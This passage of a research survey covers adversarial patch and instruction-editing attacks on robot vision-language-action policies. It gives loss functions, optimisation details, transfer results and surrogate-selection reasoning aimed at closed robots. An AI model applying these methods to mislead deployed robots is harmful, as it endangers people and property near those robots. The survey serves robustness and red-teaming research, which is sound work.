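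$$\tilde{y} = \sum_{b=1}^{256} p_b\,\frac{b}{256}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = (\tilde{y} - y_{\text{far}})^2.$$

The attacker changes the patch's pixels to reduce this loss, for one or several of the seven numbers in a movement command.

Wang and colleagues made a patch on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long and tested it on the versions for all four LIBERO suites. The patch covered 5 per cent of the image and was placed where it did not hide objects or the robot. UADA, aimed at the three position numbers, raised the failure rate to 100 per cent on all four versions, compared with averages of 23.5 per cent with no patch and 28.3 per cent with random noise. A patch made on the original OpenVLA with BridgeData V2, a collection of real-world robot recordings, also reached a 100 per cent failure rate in the simulator. On a physical UR10e arm, the attack succeeded in about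 43 per cent of trials, all on tasks that the robot could complete without a patch.

The simulated victim models all shared OpenVLA's original weights and action encoding, but differed in the demonstrations used to fine-tune them. In the supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities*, the same team tried its patches on a different model, LLaRA, in the VIMA simulator, which has four levels of difficulty. For each level, the table gives LLaRA's failure rate with no patch and with the most damaging of eight patches.

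| VIMA level | No patch | Most damaging patch | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 16.3% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 27.2% | 15.3 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 29.2% | 8.4 |
| 4 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 10.2 |

Even these increases probably overstate the transfer, because they use the best of eight patches at each level and the experiment had no random-patch control. In the team's LIBERO tests, noise alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite by 13.5 points, nearly as much as the largest increase on LLaRA.

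The loss function helps explain the poor transfer. Each adjustment to the patch follows a gradient that runs from OpenVLA's action bins back through its language model to the pixels, so the finished patch is tuned to all of these components, including some that another policy lacks. Wang, Xu and Li could not apply UADA directly to π0, because π0 has no bins from which to compute the loss. An attacker can still show π0 a patch made on OpenVLA, but the optimisation did not favour patterns that would affect both models. Wang and colleagues describe their patches as "model-specific".

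### Patches aimed at shared visual features

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks an earlier stage of the policy. Its method, UPA-RFAS, focuses on the visual features, the lists of numbers that the vision encoder and projector pass to the language model. The attacker tries to push the features of a patched image far from those of the clean image, without using any correct action as a reference.

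This can transfer only if the surrogate and the victim arrange visual information in similar ways. To check, the team fed the same images to two policies and fitted a linear regression from the surrogate's features to the victim's. It explained about 65 per cent of the variance ($R^2 \approx 0.654$), though the paper does not state which pair of models gave this figure. The team then assumed that the relation is linear apart from a limited error:

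$$f_V(x) = f_S(x)\,A + e(x), \qquad \|e(\tilde{x}) - e(x)\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_S(x)$ and $f_V(x)$ are the surrogate's and the victim's features for a clean image $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the patch. The matrix $A$ converts one set of features into the other, $e$ is the part the conversion misses, and $\varepsilon$ is the most $e$ can change when the patch is added.

Let $\Delta z = f_S(\tilde{x}) - f_S(x)$ be the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate, and $\Delta g = f_V(\tilde{x}) - f_V(x)$ the shift in the victim. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives $\Delta g = \Delta z\,A + \Delta e$, where $\Delta e$ is the change in the error. The matrix cannot shrink any shift by more than its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, and the error can cancel at most $\varepsilon$ of what remains. Therefore

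$$\|\Delta g\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is 0.3 and the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 units. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the victim's features must shift by at least 1 unit. If $\varepsilon$ is 4, the lower bound is −1, which any patch satisfies, even one that does nothing. The bound is uninformative whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least $\sigma_{\min}(A)\|\Delta z\|$. This is always the case when $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is zero, because $A$ then maps some nonzero shifts to zero.

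Lu, Yu and colleagues give no value for $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ or $\varepsilon$, and neither can be calculated from the $R^2$, which averages over images, whereas $\varepsilon$ has to hold for the worst pair of clean and patched images. They also found correlations close to 1 between the best-matched directions in the two feature spaces, but these don't determine $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, which depends on the worst-matched direction.

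π0 poses a more basic difficulty because its projector turns each image square into 2,048 numbers, while OpenVLA's produces 4,096. Any linear map from the longer list to the shorter one erases some directions, so a bound that covers every possible shift guarantees nothing for this pair. The shift caused by a particular patch may still avoid the erased directions, but even a large shift in features need not change the robot's movement. The inequality explains why attacking features is sensible, but only experiments can show whether a patch transfers.

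The loss that the attacker maximises has a term for the size of the shift and one for its direction. The directional term, for a batch of $N$ images with clean features $z_i$ and patched features $\tilde{z}_i$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,\tilde{z}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(z_i,\tilde{z}_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Raising it turns each patched image's features away from those of its own clean version. UPA-RFAS adds three refinements. Faint noise on each training image works against the patch during optimisation, so that only sturdy patterns survive. Another loss draws attention from the words of the instruction to the patch. The last one moves the patch's features towards general action words such as "put" and "open" and away from the actual instruction.

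The team removed these parts one at a time, using patches made from real-world images and OpenVLA-OFT as the victim. The full attack left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 61.5 per cent. Without both feature terms, the rate rose to 85.75 per cent. It was 70.75 per cent without the directional term alone and 64 per cent without the size term alone. Each refinement accounted for 2 points or less. The direction of the shift therefore mattered more than its size, although the bound concerns only size.

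### OpenVLA-OFT and π0 as victims

Lu, Yu and colleagues made their patches on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT and π0. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on all four LIBERO suites together, and four others were each trained on a single suite. The table shows mean success rates over the four suites, with 100 rollouts per suite.

| Victim | No patch | UPA-RFAS, made from simulated images | UPA-RFAS, made from real-world images | Best older patch, made from simulated images |
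|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one suite each | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 60.75% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% | 88.5% |

The paper labels results "physical" when the team optimised the patch on real-world images from BridgeData V2, but those tests took place in the LIBERO simulator. The only evidence from a real robot is three tasks, each run three times with the patch in view, and all nine runs failed. The team presents these runs as qualitative, with videos, and describes the policy only as a black-box VLA. Without a noise patch for comparison or a success rate for repeated normal runs, it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed to the failures.

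The OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all suites lost nearly all its successes despite its continuous output, so the form of the output does not decide whether an attack transfers. That policy had a new action head but kept the old visual features. π0 lost 6 points. It differs from OpenVLA-OFT in its ancestor model, language backbone and action head, and was trained on mostly different robot data, though both policies contain a vision encoder that began as SigLIP.

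Fine-tuning data also mattered. For the column with simulated images, the surrogate was the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. Among the suite-specific victims, success fell to 3 per cent on Long and averaged 57 per cent on the other three suites. Four of the six older patches in the comparison also cut success on Long to 3 or 4 per cent but lowered it far less on the other suites. The mean of 43.5 per cent therefore combines one victim trained on the same suite as the surrogate with three that were not. The version trained on all suites had also learned from LIBERO-Long, which may partly explain why it did so badly.

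The paper does not report a random-noise control for π0. On OpenVLA itself, it did report one, and noise lowered success from 76.5 to 71.7 per cent. A similar loss on π0 would account for most of its 6-point drop. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for π0.5. The model's success rate was 96.6 per cent with no patch, 94.6 per cent with noise, and 87.7 or 82.9 per cent with UADA patches made on OpenVLA, depending on the training images. The patches had some effect across model families, but the robot still completed more than four in five tasks.

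π0's resistance to patches made on OpenVLA does not show that its design makes it safe from attacks on images. Its close variant, π0-FAST, was much less resistant to the image attack from *FreezeVLA*, which Pang and colleagues class among those that need the victim's weights. In *AttackVLA*, that attack succeeded in 59.8 per cent of cases on π0-FAST and 95.4 per cent on OpenVLA.

### A patch in place of the robot's arm

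Wang and colleagues noticed that their patches often resembled the joints of a robot arm, although the loss was defined only on actions. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based an attack on this observation. They reason that a policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement towards an object. If its features place the arm where the patch is, it plans every movement from the wrong starting point.

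VLA-Hijack optimises a patch for two effects at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}.$$

The first term measures the similarity between the features of the patched and clean images, with extra weight on the squares that receive the most attention in the vision encoder. Fu and colleagues take these to be mainly the squares that contain the arm. Minimising the term weakens the features of the real arm. The second term pulls the patch's own features towards words such as "robot" and "claw" for five steps, and for the next five towards the average features of the real arm, which a segmentation model has cut out of the image. Pulling them towards both targets at every step instead lowered the mean failure rate on one family of victim policies from 74.25 to 66.25 per cent.

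The surrogate was the OpenVLA version for LIBERO-Spatial. The victims were the other three OpenVLA versions, four versions of UniVLA and four of CronusVLA. UniVLA learns a general representation of actions from videos and converts it into robot commands. CronusVLA processes several successive frames and outputs continuous actions. The failure rate averaged 61.64 per cent across the 11 victims but differed greatly between families. The table shows means calculated from the published rates for each suite.

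| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three siblings | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

On the sibling models, VLA-Hijack had little room to improve on UADA. Almost all of its improvement was on UniVLA, where the failure rate ranged from 25.2 per cent on Goal to 100 per cent on Object. However, Pang and colleagues report that UniVLA and OpenVLA both descend from Prismatic-7B.

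CronusVLA may be more closely related to OpenVLA than its low failure rate suggests. Fu and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of policies that, like OpenVLA, take a single frame and output tokens. Its extra frames or continuous output could protect it from the attack. Testing versions of CronusVLA with and without these features would help show whether they do.

Patches also transfer from UniVLA to OpenVLA. When Fu and colleagues made patches on the four UniVLA versions, the mean failure rate on OpenVLA was between 78 and 96 per cent, depending on the version. On CronusVLA it was between 14 and 19 per cent. OpenVLA's general fragility cannot explain the whole pattern, because patches transfer well in both directions between OpenVLA and UniVLA but poorly from either one to CronusVLA.

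Some evidence supports the explanation about the arm. An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the surrogate's failure rate from 16 to 66 per cent, while noise raised it to only 27 per cent. Wang, Xu and Li examined the features directly and found that a UADA patch creates strong robot-like features at its own location, which they call a "phantom robot". Under VLA-Hijack, the robot-like features at the arm's real location grew weaker. Their proposed defence uses the robot's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then raises an alarm if the robot-like features are elsewhere.

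But Wang, Xu and Li also found that VLA-Hijack alters features across much of the image. Such widespread changes could make a robot fail even if locating the arm had no special role. Fu and colleagues' test does not separate the two explanations. When they removed the suppression term, the attack's success against UniVLA dropped nearly to that of the older methods, as would be expected under either explanation. The picture of an arm also had almost no more effect on CronusVLA than noise did, with failure rates of 10.0 and 9.6 per cent respectively. Policies such as π0 could also locate the arm from its joint angles, but Fu and colleagues did not attack π0.

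The effect does not seem to depend on one arm's appearance. The team made another set of patches on the original OpenVLA using BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of a different arm from the one in LIBERO. The average failure rate across 12 victims was 63.68 per cent, slightly higher than before.

In the same test, the UADA patch aimed at the three position numbers averaged a failure rate of only 18.7 per cent, close to the 16.1 per cent for noise and below the 23.5 per cent for the picture of an arm. Wang and colleagues reported 100 per cent failure on the OpenVLA versions with the same surrogate and dataset, but Fu and colleagues measured between 28 and 49 per cent on those models. Wang and colleagues optimised for 2,000 iterations with six images at a time, and Fu and colleagues for 500 with four, so the older attack may not have had enough training in the newer study. The two studies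 may also have placed the patch differently. Until someone repeats both attacks under the same conditions, the comparison between them on real-world images is unreliable.

### Changing the instruction instead of the image

An attacker who can alter the instruction can attack a policy without placing anything in the camera's view. In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for breaking chatbots' safeguards, for use on VLAs. The method adds a short string of tokens to the end of the instruction, then repeatedly uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the policy closer to a chosen action and tries the best candidates. The resulting suffix usually looks like nonsense to a person.

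According to *When Alignment Fails*, Jones and colleagues later extended the method to black-box victims and found that suffixes optimised on a source model could also work on one or more target models. Their results show that transfer can happen, but not that it happens between any two model families. The success of the method itself also varies widely between policies. In *AttackVLA*, where it is called RoboGCG, it forced a static action on OpenVLA in nearly 80 per cent of cases, on the open policy SpatialVLA in 6.92 per cent, and on π0-FAST in none. *AttackVLA* suggests that OpenVLA's simple bins make it easier to attack than models with other action tokenizers. The three models also differ in their backbones and training, so the tokenizer may not be the only reason.

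*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to make small changes, readable by a person, to a robot's instructions. The model could introduce a typing error, replace a word or insert a clause, using at most four tool calls and 200 character edits. It received a reward when a robot that had succeeded with the original instruction failed with the edited one. It had no access to gradients, but training required many rollouts of one policy, π0.5, in the simulator.

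Wu and colleagues trained the attacker on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite and kept the other three for testing. They then tried it on six policies, running 15 episodes per suite, for a total of 60 per policy.

| Victim | Success with original instruction | Success with edited instruction | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, used in training | 96.7% | 80.0% | 16.7 |
| π0 | 91.7% | 65.0% | 26.7 |
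| GR00T N1.5 | 98.3% | 83.3% | 15.0 |
| X-VLA | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0% | 70.0% | 25.0 |

The attacker learned its edits on π0.5, but success fell by at least as much on four of the other policies. One episode changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points here, so the order of the six victims means little. Still, the edits do not show the loss of effectiveness that patches show outside their own policy family.

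These edits may transfer between policies because they exploit the meaning of the instruction. The average fall was 48.9 points on LIBERO-Goal, 15.5 on Long and 8.9 on each of Spatial and Object. The tasks in Goal share a scene, so only the instruction specifies which one to perform. In the other suites, the objects and their layout reveal more about the task. A change that makes an instruction ambiguous should harm any policy that depends on the instruction, whatever the policy's weights.

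An untrained attacker did nearly as much damage, which supports this reading. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose language model, the same editing tools without training it on robot rollouts. It lowered π0.5's success rate by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, but changed more than twice as many characters. Most of the damage therefore did not depend on what the trained attacker had learned about π0.5.

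Some of that damage may come from robots correctly following a changed instruction. The tools could swap an object's attribute or add a new objective, and the robot would then fail the original task without malfunctioning. To test for errors in the policy, a study should have people judge whether each edited instruction still describes the same task. The policies SABER attacks do not include OpenVLA or Octo, so its results cannot be compared directly with most of the patch studies.

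### Relatives and strangers

Octo is the obvious policy missing from these tests. A preprint search found no attacks that use it as surrogate or victim, and *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), a paper on reusing defences across policies, mentions it only as background. An experiment would take fairly little compute, because Octo is much smaller than the other policies. A researcher could fine-tune Octo and OpenVLA on the same LIBERO demonstrations, then test each policy's patches on the other. Because Octo isn't derived from an earlier model, a failure to transfer would strengthen the case that shared weights matter most.

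The patch studies used victims with different normal success rates, so a drop of 10 points does not mean the same thing in each. A rough common measure is the share of normal successes that disappears when the patch is in view,

$$1 - \frac{s_{\text{patch}}}{s_{\text{normal}}},$$

where $s_{\text{patch}}$ and $s_{\text{normal}}$ are the success rates with and without the patch. The table applies it to patches made on OpenVLA. It does not subtract the effect of random noise, which several of the studies did not measure on these victims.

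| Victim | Relation to OpenVLA | Attack | Normal successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA for other suites | Same original weights | VLA-Hijack | Nearly 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | Same original weights, new action head | UPA-RFAS | 94% |
| UniVLA | Same ancestor model | VLA-Hijack | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one suite each | Same original weights, new action head | UPA-RFAS | 55% |
| CronusVLA | Uncertain | VLA-Hijack | 14% |
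| LLaRA | Different ancestor model | UADA | 13% |
| π0.5 | Different ancestor model | UADA | 9–14% |
| π0 | Different ancestor model | UPA-RFAS | 7% |

Patches transfer strongly between related models and weakly across families. Training on the same benchmark does not explain this, because π0, π0.5 and CronusVLA had also learned LIBERO tasks and still kept most of their successes. The results fit better with the related models' weights having a common origin. The evidence is thinner for models from other families, and each of them differs from OpenVLA in several ways, including its vision encoder, training data and action head, so these experiments do not show which difference prevents transfer.

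## Predicting transfer from a shared public ancestor

A researcher who cannot get a closed robot's weights may still be able to download the public model that the robot's developers started from. If that model's weaknesses survive robot training, it can serve as a surrogate for the robot.

Pang and colleagues explain why attacks developed on a public ancestor might also work on a VLA trained from it. The VLA inherits the ancestor's ability to perceive a scene and connect words with things in it. Training on robot demonstrations should leave much of the ancestor's visual processing in place, because the demonstrations are far fewer and less varied than the images and text from which the ancestor learned. Pang and colleagues tried to attack VLAs without a surrogate VLA, which UPA-RFAS and the VLA-Hijack patch of Fu and colleagues both require.

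### A patch made on the ancestor alone

The attacker in their study has the ancestor's weights and a public collection of robot images with instructions, but has no VLA and cannot query the victim. The patch covers 5 per cent of the camera image (50 by 50 pixels out of 224 by 224) and appears at a random position in each rollout. The team also varied the patch's angle and brightness during optimisation.

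The first objective disrupts the visual tokens, the projector's output for each of the 256 image squares. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the clean image and token $j$ of the patched one. The attacker adjusts the patch to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i} c_{ii},$$

where $N$ is 256 and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The first term falls as each patched token becomes harder to recognise as the one that belongs at its position, which scrambles the information about where things are. It does not change if all the similarities fall by the same amount, so the second term pushes each patched token away from its clean counterpart directly. Both sums run over the whole image, although the patch covers only a twentieth of it. The optimisation therefore favours patches that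 disturb squares they do not cover.

The second objective suppresses evidence for the things that the instruction names. For "pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin", these would be an object (the bowl), an attribute (black) and a relation (between the plate and the ramekin). To measure the evidence, the team used a logit lens, which applies the language model's final word-scoring step to a state from partway through the model. The score for a word $q$ at visual token $i$ is

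$$s_{i}(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{norm}(h_i)^{\top} w_{q,k},$$

where $h_i$ is the token's state after the 13th layer and $w_{q,k}$ is the model's output vector for the $k$-th of the word's $K$ fragments. A high score means that the state points towards that word. The attacker lowers the scores, with most weight on the squares where the clean image gave the strongest evidence.

The instruction only determines which words the attacker suppresses. It does not affect the visual states, because Prismatic, the ancestor in the main experiments, receives the image before the text, and each position can use information only from earlier positions.

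The joint patch combines the two objectives and is more effective when they are introduced in sequence. The team optimised for vision alone during the first 300 steps, then added the second objective only while the average similarity between clean and patched tokens stayed at or below 0.45. On LIBERO-Spatial, this schedule reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 39.0 per cent, compared with 47.0 per cent when both objectives were active from the start.

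### Effects on OpenVLA and UniVLA

Pang and colleagues made patches on Prismatic-7B and tested them on two of its descendants, OpenVLA and UniVLA. They ran 500 rollouts per LIBERO suite and averaged over five patches for each method. The table shows mean success rates over the four suites.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Vision objective | 35.50% | 48.05% |
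| Instruction objective | 41.40% | 56.50% |
| Joint, made from LIBERO images | 33.20% | 45.95% |
| Joint, made from BridgeData V2 images | 32.90% | 46.85% |

The joint patch roughly halved each policy's normal successes, although part of each drop comes from the patch blocking some of the view. Most of the effect came from disrupting the visual tokens, and adding the instruction objective lowered success by only about 2 more points.

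The attacker did not need images from the victim's surroundings. Patches made from BridgeData V2 worked about as well in the simulator as patches made from LIBERO images. For the instruction objective alone, the real-world BridgeData images worked better. To test whether quantity alone explained this, the team cut the BridgeData set from 6,000 frames to 500, the size of the LIBERO set. OpenVLA's success rate under attack was then 39.2 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent for LIBERO images, so the variety of images seems to help as well as the number.

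The team also compared the movements that OpenVLA predicted for the same frame with and without a patch. They converted the average distance $d$ between the two predictions into a similarity, $e^{-d}$, which was 0.48 for the optimised joint patch and 0.52 for random noise. These correspond to distances of 0.73 and 0.65, so the optimised patch moved the prediction only about 12 per cent further than noise did. Yet on the same suite, the robot completed 39.0 per cent of its tasks with the optimised patch and 66.2 per cent with noise. This larger difference may arise because small errors accumulate over a rollout, or because a few frames had much larger errors than the average.

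Pang and colleagues conclude that the attack is strongest on tasks that depend on locating an object precisely, but the proportional losses in success don't support this. On OpenVLA, success with the joint patch was 27.2 points lower than with noise on the Spatial suite and only 8.3 points lower on Long. But OpenVLA completed just 21.5 per cent of the Long tasks with noise in view, so it had few successes left to lose. Relative to success with noise, the joint patch reduced success by 41 per cent on Spatial and 39 per cent on Long. On UniVLA, the reduction was smaller on Spatial, at 41 per cent, than on Long, at 56 per cent.

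### Patches from the wrong ancestor

Pang and colleagues made patches on two other vision-language models to test whether any heavily optimised pattern would confuse OpenVLA, in which case the choice of ancestor would not matter. OpenVLA's success rate was 49.0 per cent with random noise in view.

| Patch made on | Relation to OpenVLA | Vision objective | Instruction objective | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
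| Prismatic-7B | Ancestor | 35.5% | 41.4% | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same language backbone, different vision encoder | 44.6% | 44.9% | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Different language backbone, partly related vision encoder | 49.0% | 49.8% | 48.7% |

Patches from PaliGemma did no more harm than noise. Patches from LLaVA did slightly more, so sharing a language backbone gives some transfer but not much. The team attributes LLaVA's weaker result to its vision encoder, CLIP, which OpenVLA does not use. That is plausible, but LLaVA also has its own projector, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

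PaliGemma's vision encoder began as SigLIP, which is also one of OpenVLA's two encoders, but this shared ancestry gave the attacker no measurable advantage. Knowing that a closed robot "uses SigLIP" is therefore not enough to identify a good surrogate.

### The failure on π0.5

π0.5 descends from PaliGemma, so PaliGemma should have been the right surrogate for it. Pang and colleagues made one patch for each of its two camera views. The joint patches lowered its success rate from 96.6 to 93.6 per cent, while noise lowered it to 94.6. The strongest ancestor patch in the test left it at 92.2 per cent.

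They offer two explanations. Physical Intelligence changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters when it trained π0.5, so the ancestor's internal representations may no longer match π0.5's. The second is that π0.5 produces actions by flow matching, whose repeated refinement may smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the motors. They cannot separate these explanations, because π0.5 is the only PaliGemma descendant they tested and it has both properties.

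OpenVLA's developers also retrained its vision encoder, but patches from Prismatic still worked on it. Retraining can therefore explain the difference only if π0.5 moved further from its ancestor than OpenVLA did, or in a direction that damaged transfer more. All four models are public, so anyone could check this by feeding the same images to each ancestor and its descendant and measuring how similar their visual tokens are.

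*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of attacks that corrupt a policy's stored weights, provides some direct evidence of smoothing. After a small change to the random noise from which flow matching starts, the final actions moved only 0.16 to 0.38 times as much as the noise did in π0, and 0.04 to 0.22 times as much in π0.5. The paper presents these figures as exploratory and does not claim that they explain the policies' resistance.

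A patch also differs from a change in the starting noise, because it stays in the image during every refinement step. Suppose each of the ten steps multiplies any existing error by $r$, while the patched image adds a new error $b$. The final error is

$$g = b\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{9}) = b\,\frac{1-r^{10}}{1-r}.$$

If the head shrinks an error in the starting noise to a fifth of its size, then $r^{10} = 0.2$ and $r \approx 0.85$. The error from the patch is then about $5.4b$, compared with $10b$ without smoothing. In this simplified model, a head that removes 80 per cent of a disturbance in the noise still passes on more than half of a steady disturbance in the image.

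Real networks can amplify an error introduced early in refinement. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) describes a patch designed for flow matching, placed over the gripper in the wrist camera's view and optimised to corrupt only the first refinement step. With access to the victim's weights, Tae and Lee eliminated 99.8 per cent of π0's normal successes and 99.3 per cent of π0.5's. When the patch was present for only a single early step, the resulting error shrank at first and then grew about threefold, although the later steps used clean images. Smoothing therefore does not make these policies safe, though it may still protect them from patches that were not designed to defeat it.

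Tae and Lee's comparisons also suggest that retraining isn't the whole explanation. They ran the feature-disrupting attack of Xu and colleagues on π0.5 with full access to the policy, so any drift from PaliGemma was irrelevant. The attack removed 1.5 per cent of normal successes, less than the 6.5 per cent removed by a random patch. Something after the vision encoder must have limited the disturbance's effect. That could be the action head, but the patch appeared only in the wrist view, so the policy could still use its other camera.

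π0.5 seems hard to distract in general. In Pang and colleagues' tests, noise cost UniVLA about 25 points and π0.5 only 2, although the two had similar success rates without a patch. A second camera could account for some of this. The UADA patches made on OpenVLA nevertheless did more damage to π0.5 than any patch from its own ancestor, so some disturbances from outside the family do get through the action head.

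A common ancestor also doesn't guarantee transfer between two descendants. When Tae and Lee moved their larger patches between π0 and π0.5 without further optimisation, π0.5 lost 8.9 per cent of its normal successes and π0 lost 24.7 per cent.

π0-FAST, the variant of π0 that outputs tokens, would make a better test of the two explanations. If patches from PaliGemma harmed π0-FAST and not π0, the action head would be the likelier reason for the failure. If they harmed neither, retraining would be. The experimenter should first confirm that the patches disrupt PaliGemma itself, since a patch that fails on its own surrogate reveals nothing about inheritance.

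### What makers disclose about their robots' ancestry

The attacker must know the ancestor, and Pang and colleagues note that concealing it would reduce the risk considerably. Google DeepMind has partly disclosed the ancestry of Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a closed VLA that builds on "Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology and our on-device Gemma models", according to its model card. Gemma models have public weights, so this VLA has at least one public relative.

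The card leaves out most of what an attacker would want to know, including the Gemma version, the vision encoder, and how much training changed the original model. It describes the training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. It describes the outputs as "robot actions as numerical values", which is equally consistent with flow matching, a small regression network or decoded tokens. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether On-Device 2 resembles OpenVLA or π0.5 on either of the two conditions under which Pang and colleagues propose that an attack fails.

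PaliGemma is a practical surrogate because it contains the Gemma language model and researchers already have attack code for it. But a shared language model may not be enough for a patch to transfer well. LLaVA shared OpenVLA's language backbone, yet patches made on it improved on noise by only about a third as much as patches made on OpenVLA's true ancestor. If On-Device 2 uses a different vision encoder or projector from PaliGemma's, a patch made on PaliGemma could fail even though the robot inherited other weaknesses from Gemma.

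The exact ancestor of Google's planner is known to be Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it is less useful to an attacker because its weights are closed. A researcher can send images to both models to check whether an image that misleads the general-purpose model also misleads the planner, but cannot calculate gradients on either.

Physical Intelligence is a different case because it has published some of its own earlier models. For the newer models that the company runs on its own servers, an earlier one such as π0.5 may be a closer surrogate than PaliGemma because it has already been trained on robot data. A researcher would have to confirm that the newer models still have the same ancestor.

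Nvidia's GR00T is an open family of base models for humanoids, and a company that fine-tunes one starts from a complete public VLA, including its action head. An attacker could then work on GR00T directly instead of on the vision-language model beneath it. But a maker that says it "uses GR00T" may mean in a research demonstration, in simulation tools or in the software of the robots it sells, and the ancestor may change between product versions. A study should treat the ancestry of humanoids from Figure, 1X, Tesla or Unitree as unknown unless the maker has named a base model and version for the product under test.

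### From public encoders to closed vision-language models

No experiment in this line of work has yet tested a patch developed on a public ancestor against a proprietary VLA. The nearest evidence comes from closed vision-language models, which also have hidden encoders and hidden training but are easy to query.

*ADVEDM* (2025) attacks models that plan for robots and cars by changing the image so that one object disappears from the model's description while the rest stays recognisable. Earlier attacks disrupted the whole image, and a planner that no longer recognises anything in its instructions tends to report an error and stop. Under ADVEDM, the planner instead produces a valid plan for the wrong scene. In one example, the planner was told to clear away a CD and place a toy figure on a triangle. It did not detect the triangle, so it cleared away the CD and left the figure where it was.

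The object-removal attack succeeded in 68.8 per cent of tests on 100 photographs of tabletop scenes when the researchers had access to the victim's encoder. To attack closed models, they optimised against four public encoders at once (three versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP). GPT-4o then omitted the target object in 58 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.0 in 55 per cent and Claude 3.5 in 60 per cent, while the answers still included about 70 per cent of the other objects. The closed-model tests used 100 everyday photographs, not robot scenes.

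Newer closed models have the same weakness. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) alter one photograph so that its features in several public encoders match those of a second, chosen photograph. They then ask a closed model to describe the altered image. The attack counts as a success if another model judges that the description has the same subject as the second photograph. The table gives their results for 1,000 pairs of photographs per model.

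| Closed model | Success of the attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 55.7–61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash matters most here because that model is the immediate ancestor of Google's robot planner. An attacker with only public encoders could mislead it about the subject of a photograph more than three-quarters of the time. Jia and colleagues did not test the planner, and its additional training may have changed how it responds.

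Other work supports this conclusion. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The evidence on whether newer models resist better is mixed. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more resistant than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 resisted better than their predecessors, but the newer Gemini did slightly worse. Success also depends heavily on the attack method. On the six closed models in Jia and colleagues' main comparison, the success rate averaged 0.1 per cent for the weakest older attack and 75 per cent for their own, so testing only the older attack would have made the models look almost immune.

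Attacking several encoders together seems to improve transfer. In preliminary tests against GPT-4o, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports success rates of 13 and 16 per cent for images made on each of two open models alone, and 41 per cent for images made on both together. Adding two more models raised the rate only to 45 per cent. In the same paper's tests on different kinds of encoder, the success rate was 82 per cent on CLIP, 45 per cent on SigLIP and 39 per cent on InternViT.

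In the wrong-ancestor test, Pang and colleagues optimised each patch on one model, and patches optimised on PaliGemma alone did not transfer to OpenVLA. They did not try combining Prismatic's relatives, PaliGemma and CLIP-based models. If an ensemble works for patches as it does for whole images, an attacker might not need to know which Gemma model a robot's policy came from. Testing this on open policies, with the true ancestor left out of the ensemble, would take fairly few resources.

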